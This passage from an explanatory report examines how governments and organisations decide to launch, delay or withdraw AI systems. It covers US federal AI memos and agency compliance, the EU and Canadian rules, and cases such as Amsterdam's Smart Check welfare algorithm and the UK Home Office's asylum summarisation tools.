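5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and use it.

An agency could do all this and still run a bad system. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk, but the memo sets no level of error or harm at which the official must refuse. Agencies must also plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until they fix it, and to stop altogether if they can't reduce the risks properly. The first duty amounts to a delay and the second to a rejection, but the agency decides what level is appropriate.

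The seven safeguards overlap only partly with the five candidate no-go conditions for the benefits office. The safeguards cover human review and appeals, but they include traceability only "where possible", don't require the agency to explain a decision to the person it affects, and leave most data security to other federal rules. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's division by 26.

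Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt in or out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo doesn't define "limited", so an agency could call six months of suspensions in one region a pilot.

### The stricter memo of 2024

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The two memos have much the same structure, but M-24-10 came closer to setting a minimum standard that a system had to meet. Under M-24-10, agencies had to weigh a system's expected benefits against its risks, and "should not use the AI" if the benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". They also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, at least where they couldn't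 measure its benefits in numbers.

The benefits office calculated that suspending payments without review would be about £1.8 million a year worse than doing nothing. Under the 2024 memo, that result would have been a reason not to use the system, whereas under the 2025 memo the office would record it in the impact assessment and an official could still accept the risk. The memos differ less than this suggests, because the 2024 memo said "should" rather than "must" and agencies did their own weighing under both.

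The 2024 memo imposed three duties that are not among the seven safeguards of 2025. Agencies had to stop using AI to make decisions if they could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. They had to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. They also had to let those people choose a human alternative where practicable, except when the system was used only to detect fraud.

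Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the earlier memo or stop using the AI, and could ask OMB for up to a year more. The new administration replaced the memo four months after that deadline, which left little time to find out whether its stricter test would have stopped any uses of AI.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

The 2025 rule has been tested more fully. Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, analysed the inventories for 2025 in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

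FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The table gives the main results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
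| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
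| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

The deadline evidently made some agencies do the required work, or at least report doing it. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missing safeguard could matter a great deal. But the inventories are self-reported, so a completed entry shows only that the agency says it has a safeguard. Nobody has measured whether fewer people suffered harm as a result.

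Agencies complied least when the rule required them to stop using a system. The Environmental Protection Agency still listed its high-impact use as deployed although it had not met all the requirements. The memo sets no penalty for this and creates no rights for the public, so someone in Ana's position could not use it to make an agency switch off a system.

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its update in July. Its operations had been limited for more than 50 days during a government shutdown in the spring, though agencies had known the deadline for a year. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had retired "Hurricane Score", which rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. That may be the most consequential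 withdrawal of the episode, but it is hard to credit to the rule. The score had been in use since February 2019, and a Brookings researcher could only guess that it had not helped as intended.

The same update moved a tool that analyses vehicle licence plates back to "pilot", although the department said it had been operational since September 2025. The department removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress", and gave no reason for the change. If an agency can relabel a working system as a pilot, it can use the pilot exemption to avoid the duty to stop.

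### Changing the label

An agency can also avoid the rule by deciding that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four that they labelled high-impact.

Agencies often give the reason that the output is not a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security gave this reason for ELITE, a lead-generating tool from the software company Palantir, saying that the tool only produces standardised addresses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer,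 but it would also cover simple tools, such as a spreadsheet that sorts claims by date.

The safeguards an AI use receives can depend on whether it is labelled high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services gave that label to only two of its nearly 450 uses, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. In *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, FedScoop reported that the department no longer gives extra safeguards to a planned tool that would make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays by future nurses and other health workers. An applicant whose essay scored badly might well think that the tool had decided the outcome.

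Some relabelling is probably right. The two uses that Energy relabelled, for example, were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. At Health and Human Services, an earlier entry described a tool that would recommend which child-safety reports staff should read first. A similar entry now describes only extracting facts from the reports and checking that they are complete. If the department dropped the ranking, the rule may have led it to choose a safer use, but it may have changed only the description, which would leave the children no better protected.

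Brookings also found more continuity than the individual cases suggest. Of the uses it could match across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 kept their high-risk status, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The narrow readings also predate the current administration. Just Security, a law and policy site, criticised Homeland Security for interpreting the 2024 memo narrowly, and that memo's definition also used the words "a principal basis".

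### Hiring tools

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, tried to settle how the phrase "high-impact" applies to recruitment. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) treats several common uses of AI, including résumé screening, as generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and bases the decision on them. If officials simply approve the system's output, or record reasons that only restate the system's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

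This is a sensible account of real review, and stricter than many agencies' own explanations. But the agency chooses the label before it uses the tool, and can only find out later whether officials are reading the files. An official with 300 applications would need 40 hours to read them in full at eight minutes each. If the software highlighted the relevant lines and the official still checked the documents, it might take 25 hours. Reading only the software's summaries would take five. A busy official will be tempted to read only the summaries, and if they do, the use becomes high-impact even though the software hasn't changed.

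Testing, monitoring and training would help the agency notice, but the memo requires them only for uses that are already high-impact. OPM partly fills this gap by asking agencies to check samples for accuracy, keep each hiring action auditable and preserve ways to have a rejection reconsidered. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, generally welcomed the guidance as clear. But he objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, which obviously affects who gets the job, and still avoid the minimum safeguards (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

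OPM's reason for the guidance is that too much caution also does harm. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. An employee who tries a new tool risks being blamed if it goes wrong, while others benefit if it works, so many people do nothing. Applicants then wait longer or take other jobs. This is a good argument for clear rules, but it doesn't show that the seven safeguards cause much of the delay.

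### The case for waivers

M-25-21 also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard. The officer must find in writing, based on an assessment of the particular system, that the safeguard would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must renew it every year. The agency must publish a summary. The 2024 memo had almost the same test.

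The first ground is easy to defend, because a safeguard can hurt the people it's meant to protect. Suppose there is a flood, and a system can find the 3,000 benefit claimants who live in flooded streets so that the benefits office can send each of them £200. An independent review would take three weeks. If one in ten payments would go to the wrong person, skipping the review costs £60,000, while waiting for it leaves 2,700 flooded households without the money when they need it most. The office should skip the review, particularly if it doesn't try to recover the mistaken payments.

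The second ground protects the agency rather than the public. An agency could cite a staff shortage, like the one Will reported at the Agriculture Department, as an impediment to avoid human review, even though mistakes are more likely to get through when reviewers are lacking. A waiver on this ground is more acceptable for payments than for suspensions.

Waivers also have an advantage over relabelling, because a waiver removes only a named safeguard from a named system and makes one senior official responsible, while relabelling removes all seven safeguards. Yet agencies relabelled many uses, while FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. One was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had classed as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies presumably relabel because it is easier. M-25-21 requires a public summary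 and justification for relabelling as well, but Homeland Security's July inventory gave no justification for downgrading an identity tool for travellers, and the department erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in. If OMB enforced that requirement, agencies would have less reason to relabel a system instead of openly waiving a safeguard.

A waiver can also be so broad that it defeats the rule. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and improper predictions of people's future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can grant a waiver without independent review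 or notice to Congress or the public, and that the waiver never expires.

The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. An officer who waives any of the seven safeguards must therefore still meet the tests in M-25-21. But M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so it does little to limit waivers of the department's own bans, which cover some of the most serious cases.

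### Europe, Canada and the NIST framework

The EU's AI Act is stricter than the American memo in some ways. Besides social scoring, it bans predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. A deployer can't waive these bans, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

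Under the Act, a deployer must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the authorities. The deployer itself judges whether it has such a reason, and an office that rarely checks its suspensions is unlikely to find one. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the authorities. Like the American impact assessment, this assessment sets no standard that the system must meet.

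The Act also has an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, which resembles the American "principal basis" test. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so a supplier could not use it for software that rates claimants by their personal details. The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties to suspend a system and to assess its effects on rights, like the logging rules, will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so nobody can yet say whether they work.

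Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making relies on approval before launch. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so an agency could not avoid it by arguing that its tool only advises. It also covers simple rule-based software. A federal department answers a questionnaire about the system and publishes the results, and the score puts the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels a human must make the final decision, and the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and strong safeguards reduce the score by 15%. That could move a system scoring 55% from the third level to the second, where software may make the final decision.

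The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and lets each organisation set the level of risk at which it stops. Two benefits offices with the same software and the same 5,880 false flags could therefore both follow the framework carefully, and one might suspend payments while the other refused to. The framework advises an organisation that has stopped, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, to resume only once it can manage the risks.

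## Why do organisations refuse or withdraw AI systems in practice?

The April 2026 deadline led US agencies to retire only a few systems. Organisations also stop AI projects when no rule requires it. To find out why, Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic papers, news stories, industry reports and similar sources, and sorted the reasons into six categories.

- Ethical concerns, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or misuse.
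- Stakeholder feedback from users, employees, campaigners or the people a system affects. This is a separate category because some organisations take a problem seriously only when somebody complains about it.
- Development challenges. The team may lack good data, or be unable to measure what it wants to predict, or the model may not work well enough.
- Organisational dynamics, such as a change of priorities or the loss of a senior sponsor.
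- Resource constraints, including money, computing power, expertise and time.
- Legal and regulatory concerns, including the risk of being sued.

### What the public sees and what insiders report

Chappidi and Singh then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases. The first came from a crowdsourced public database of AI incidents, in which 91 of 2,109 entries described an organisation abandoning a system. The second came from a survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five others that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped. The table shows how many cases involved each reason, and most cases involved several.

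| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development challenges | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Resource constraints | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

(The paper's text gives slightly different database counts for four of the categories, most noticeably 3 instead of 10 for organisational dynamics.)

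In the database, 85% of the abandoned systems were already in use when the organisation dropped them. About half of the 81 cases that raised ethical concerns involved discrimination, and about half involved privacy or security. In the survey, many projects ended before launch, while the team was still defining the problem, collecting data or testing the model.

The two sets differ mainly because cases are collected differently. A system usually enters an incident database because it caused a public controversy, and journalists can discover a discriminatory result more easily than a budget decision. Suppose organisations abandon 1,000 projects, 100 over ethical concerns and 900 for other reasons. If journalists hear about 40 of the 100 but only 5 of the 900, ethical concerns will account for 89% of the publicly known cases but only 10% of all abandonments.

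The survey is too small and unrepresentative to establish the true figure either. Even if its 17 cases were a random sample, the share involving ethical concerns could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 41%. But Chappidi and Singh recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and other professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Few of the projects made decisions about people. One, for example, would have summarised notifications for software engineers. The closest to a benefits decision was a chatbot for people applying to a public assistance programme. The respondent's reasons for dropping it included misinformation, changed priorities, no definition of success, and low use during the pilot.

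An organisation's stated reason may be incomplete. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it produced misinformation. When Stanford took it offline, the university's spokesperson cited the cost of running it as a factor and did not mention misinformation.

Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. In one of the five projects that went ahead, the respondent had warned that software for extracting details from leases would produce false details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Many of the abandoned projects could resume, for instance if staff had more time. These projects weren't clearly delayed or rejected, because nobody had named a defect to fix or ruled them out for good.

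### How outside pressure works

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon because of harm. Organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using the other 16. The paper divides the campaigns into six stages, which can overlap or repeat.

1. Discovery: someone notices the harm and starts to object.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about the system.
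3. Dissemination: they publicise it.
4. Dialogue: they put their case to the organisation, which may answer, ignore or try to discredit them.
5. Decision: the organisation, or a court or regulator, decides whether the system should continue.
6. Death: the organisation stops using it.

In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. Nobody in the state could explain the cuts. Officials resisted for years, and the state stopped using the algorithm only after pressure from the people affected, their lawyers and the press, and after a state court had invalidated it.

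Other organisations abandoned a system within hours of someone discovering the harm. Johnson and colleagues link the difference to factors such as how much the public knew about the system, how visible the criticism was and what regulation applied. They chose the cases partly because they were well documented, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. They also relied on public sources and suspect that some organisations had unstated financial reasons.

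### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, its algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, without a court order. The city began designing it in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written by journalists to whom the city gave the model and test results. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the algorithm would help the city investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

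The city took many precautions. It chose an interpretable model that used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also get training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

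The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The city dropped age and some other variables after hearing from the council, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam's first model did badly on the city's own fairness test, which required it to wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. The next table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of the journalists' methods.

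| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

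To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to applications with real problems and more weight to sound ones. They did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had also tested the caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

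The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot. It flagged more people than the old process did, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the past cases used to train the model deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The bias is harder to explain, though chance may be part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike.

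The pilot also had no comparison group of applications screened the old way at the same time, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening. That may help to explain why the city's research platform gave a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

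Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The team had proposed a delay, but the city has in effect rejected this use of AI. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare adviser, said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

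Critics thought the city should never have begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, argued that correcting one bias could leave others that would be very hard to detect, such as a bias against migrant women in certain postcodes. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start. She and some colleagues wondered whether the money, an estimated €535,000, could have paid for more personal contact with welfare recipients. The Participation Council's distrust seems to be widely shared. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which offering a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

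Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the Smart Check project, found the decision to stop it difficult because the city would go back to relying on caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, similarly asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city has since repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' bias, and the criticism of that double standard is fair. It is not a good reason to keep Smart Check, which had failed to reduce investigations or find problems more reliably.

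### Covidence's screening feature

Covidence, a company that makes software for systematic reviews, withheld a feature before any customer could use it. A systematic review tries to find every relevant study on a question, often a medical one, and researchers may screen thousands of papers to do it. The feature would have excluded irrelevant papers automatically, leaving researchers to check the exclusions afterwards.

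Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* explains that the company decides how well a feature must perform by asking how much damage an error could do and how much control the researcher keeps. One feature would make the first decision about whether to exclude a study, and a wrong exclusion could change a review's conclusions. Covidence therefore required a recall of 98%, meaning the feature had to keep at least 98% of the relevant studies. It chose that figure after surveying its users.

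The feature's average recall was 98.6%, but recall in individual reviews ranged from 65.7% to 100%. A high average can hide a failure in a single review. If the feature kept every relevant study in 24 reviews and 65.7% of them in a 25th, its average would still be 98.6%, but the researchers on the 25th review would lose about a third of their evidence.

Covidence did launch a feature that suggests who sponsored a study. Its errors matter less, and researchers must accept or reject each suggestion, so the company required only 80–85% on its two measures. In a test of 107 studies, the feature found all the sponsors, and 92.2% of its suggestions were right.

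This is Covidence's own account, and neither feature made decisions about people. The company also had a commercial reason to be careful, because its customers' reputations depend on finding the evidence. But a benefits office could reason the same way. If its system worked well on average but badly in one town, the people in that town would still lose their money.

### The dispute over the UK's asylum tools

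The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases, both based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One summarises interviews with people seeking asylum, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries those people have left. The department has so far kept using both tools, although *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, calls on it to suspend them and commission an independent audit.

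In the Home Office's pilot of its asylum summarisation tool, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. After the tool's full launch in April 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries and 22% failed an initial assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed, or 15% of the original 203. These rates may not be comparable with the pilot's because the Home Office hasn't made clear what counts as a failure.

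Open Rights Group also objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries. If the experts chose the 203 at random, the sample still gives a useful estimate of the error rate. The true initial failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%, however many summaries the tool produced. But checking so few protects almost none of the people whose summaries are wrong. If 15% of roughly 70,000 summaries were unfit to use, about 10,500 people would be affected. The department has no comparable checks on the country information tool.

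A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department said it monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year.

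The Home Office's defence of its AI summaries depends on whether caseworkers still read all the evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister told Parliament that they must do so before deciding a claim. Yet in the pilot, caseworkers with summaries got through each transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. A summary might help someone read the whole transcript faster, or it might encourage them to skip parts of it. The Home Office could find out by planting errors in test summaries and counting how many caseworkers notice them.

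After the pilot, the department said the tools didn't appear to affect the quality of decisions, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. Open Rights Group has since found that the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions was about 42% lower from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. This gives little support to the claim that the tools save time, though it doesn't show that they slowed anyone down, because staffing or the mix of cases may have changed.

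Open Rights Group demands a suspension and an audit, but it also campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, so a good audit result might not satisfy it. A suspension could still make sense for the Home Office as a delay. It could stop using the summaries until a random sample of them met a published error limit and caseworkers had shown that they catch the remaining mistakes.

### Why launching is easier than stopping

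The Home Office could measure within a pilot how many minutes it saved, but a refugee wrongly refused because an AI summary left out a sentence may never learn of the omission. Asylum claimants are not told when caseworkers use AI to summarise their cases, so they can hardly begin the first of Johnson and colleagues' six stages. Open Rights Group needed six months, the help of two MPs and several freedom of information requests to gather its evidence. Amsterdam, by contrast, gave journalists its model and ran their tests on its own data.

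Amsterdam could also stop more easily because it had set goals to judge the pilot against, and its caseworkers could resume the screening. Groot Wassink had a reason to stop because he expected to be blamed for a biased system, whereas a manager who expects to be blamed for wasting the development budget has a reason to continue. Covidence also had a threshold to apply, and no customer yet relied on the feature it withheld.

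Financial arguments may persuade an organisation to stop a system when ethical objections have not. Chappidi and Singh suggest that teams could spell out the costs of maintenance, lawsuits and public resistance. Such arguments work only if the organisation bears the costs. The invented benefits office would save money by suspending every flagged claim, because the harm falls on claimants. If it had to pay £600 in compensation to each person it wrongly suspended, it would instead lose about £1.8 million a year and have a financial reason to stop the suspensions.

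## How should an organisation decide between going ahead, delaying and rejecting?

Having to pay compensation would give the benefits office a reason to stop a harmful system, but its managers would still have to decide how good a system must be to pass. A system may explain its flags well and keep data safe but leave the office with no way to compensate the people it harms. Whether that system passes depends on how the managers combine these results.

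### Averages and vetoes

Suppose an organisation scores a system out of 10 on each of the five candidate no-go conditions. The system gets 9 for explanation, data security, human review and audit, but 1 for correction of harm. Its average is 7.4, so it passes if the organisation requires an average of at least 7. It fails if the organisation requires at least 5 on every condition, because the high scores can't then offset the 1.

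In an average, a strong score on one component fully makes up for a weak one on another. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a set of European Commission training slides, calls this perfect substitutability. The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, allows less of it. It gives the same system 5.8, a fail. But if the lowest score were 3 instead of 1, it would give 7.2 and the system would pass. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), which proposes a release score for AI agents, therefore combines a geometric mean with vetoes. Certain faults cap an agent's score just below the level it needs, however well it does otherwise.

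Averaging is defensible when a strength makes up for a weakness, usually because the same people experience both. For example, claimants might accept a slower system if it requires half as many documents. If one safeguard can't replace another, a veto is defensible. If the office has no power to refund Ana, a perfect audit trail showing how it wronged her doesn't help her. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mainly for people who rank countries, also advises against averaging when a gain on one goal can't compensate for a loss on another.

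Vetoes are a poor way to choose between acceptable systems. A system that scores 5 on everything passes, while one with four 9s and a 4 fails, though many people would prefer the second. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes that an organisation first exclude any use that fails a minimum rights condition, counting missing evidence as a failure, and then compare the remaining options on their overall merits. Nobody has tested this proposal in practice, but the order suits the benefits office, which can trade speed against cost once it knows that it can correct its mistakes.

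### Is the organisation ready?

A good system can fail these conditions because of the organisation that adopts it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes a framework with five dimensions, Institutional Alignment Readiness, for judging whether a public body is ready to use a particular system at a particular scale.

| Dimension | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|
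| Institutional and operational compatibility | Someone with authority to approve, limit or refuse the system, trained staff, and a procedure that fits their daily work |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represent the people concerned, and the means to keep collecting them |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the system, and somewhere to refer people who need help |
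| Fiscal sustainability | Money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent where the law requires it, and a way to contest results |

The framework distinguishes three kinds of deficit. If a deficit is blocking, the organisation must not deploy the system. If it is a scoping deficit, the organisation can only run a pilot, and if it is a monitoring deficit, the organisation can go ahead while tracking the problem. For example, unresolved doubts about whether departments may legally share data could block a system, while a shortage of trained operators might only restrict it to a few sites.

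Legara and colleagues based the framework on two projects in the Philippine school system. The first estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that staff can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, then spent over six months negotiating access to more schools, site by site. About a dozen schools have used the system, but the team held back a wider rollout because the data covered too few kinds of school and it was unclear who would see the children it flagged.

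The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. It replaced an earlier idea that the team dropped because the necessary data did not exist. Before any wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and rules to prevent stigmatising labels. They also wanted a plan for continuing the work if the leadership changed. The system is still in a limited pilot.

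Both projects stalled for reasons that an accuracy test would not have revealed. But Legara and colleagues work for the institutions behind the projects and derived the framework from the same two cases, so the cases can't also validate it. They say each dimension is necessary in its own right, but they set no thresholds and say that two cases don't justify a general veto. A benefits office could use the framework to find out what is missing, but would have to decide for itself which gaps should stop it from going ahead.

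### Which decisions, and which cases?

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from the business research centre MIT CISR, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity:** the data largely settle the answer | Routine: automate | Consequential: automate within set limits, with people handling exceptions |
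| **High ambiguity:** several answers are reasonable | Exploratory: experiment with AI while people check the results | Strategic: people decide with AI's support |

The matrix measures risk mainly by the financial, operational and reputational effects on the company. By that standard, wrongly suspending Ana's payment might count as low-risk, because most of the harm falls on her. The office would have to measure the risk to her to get a sensible answer. Every cell also involves some use of AI, so the matrix is useful for dividing work between people and software but not for deciding when to refuse AI. The telecoms provider One New Zealand, one of the companies MIT CISR describes, did set something close to a veto: it must never get a customer's price wrong.

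An organisation can also reject a system for some cases and use it for others. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call this algorithmic resignation. The organisation sets rules in advance that hide the system's output when the system is too uncertain, when the user is likely to do better without it, or when the law requires an unaided human decision.

Suppose 1,500 of the benefits office's 7,800 flags fall on people with seasonal work, and only 30 of those flags (2%) are right, which is no better than picking claims at random. If the office stopped using the system for seasonal workers, it would spare 1,470 people a false flag, a quarter of all false flags, and miss 30 irregular claims. It would save £45,000 on letters and lose £36,000 in recoveries. The remaining flags would be right 30% of the time instead of 25%.

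Hiding the model's output in cases it is likely to get wrong only works if the office can identify those cases beforehand, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Bhatt and Sargeant also suggest a milder measure, showing the output with a warning, but they offer no experiment comparing the two. The evidence on automation bias is a reason to prefer hiding the output where a mistake could cause someone to lose their income.

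### When is it worth waiting?

If a system has a defect that the organisation can fix, delay is better than launching now when the expected harm avoided exceeds the net benefit lost while waiting. Let *B* be the monthly net benefit of launching instead of using the best alternative, leaving out any harm from the defect. Let *p* be the probability that the defect is serious, *H* the monthly harm if it is, and *T* the number of months needed to fix it. Delay is better when

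*pHT* > *BT*.

*T* cancels out, so the organisation only has to compare the two monthly amounts. Suppose the supplier of the office's AI system cuts its price from £300,000 to £144,000 a year. If the office sends letters while payments continue, the system is then worth £10,000 a month more than the simple rule (£120,000 a year). But its letters leave out some of the reasons for a flag, as Ana's did. If this omission is serious, 49 of the 490 people falsely flagged each month will fail to clear themselves and suffer £600 of harm each, or £29,400 in all. Delay is better if the chance that the omission is serious is above 34%.

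The length of the delay matters when a launch is costly to undo. Let *F* be the one-off cost of backing out if the defect proves serious. Delay is then better when

*p*(*HT* + *F*) > *BT*.

Suppose it would cost £50,000 to retrain staff in the old procedure, and the chance of a serious defect is 20%. Launching now would gain an average of £4,120 a month after allowing for the harm, but the expected cost of returning to the old procedure would be £10,000. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lasts no more than about 2.4 months. *H* should include the full value of harm that nobody can repair, such as an eviction. An office that refuses to put a price on evictions should treat the risk of causing them as a veto on launching.

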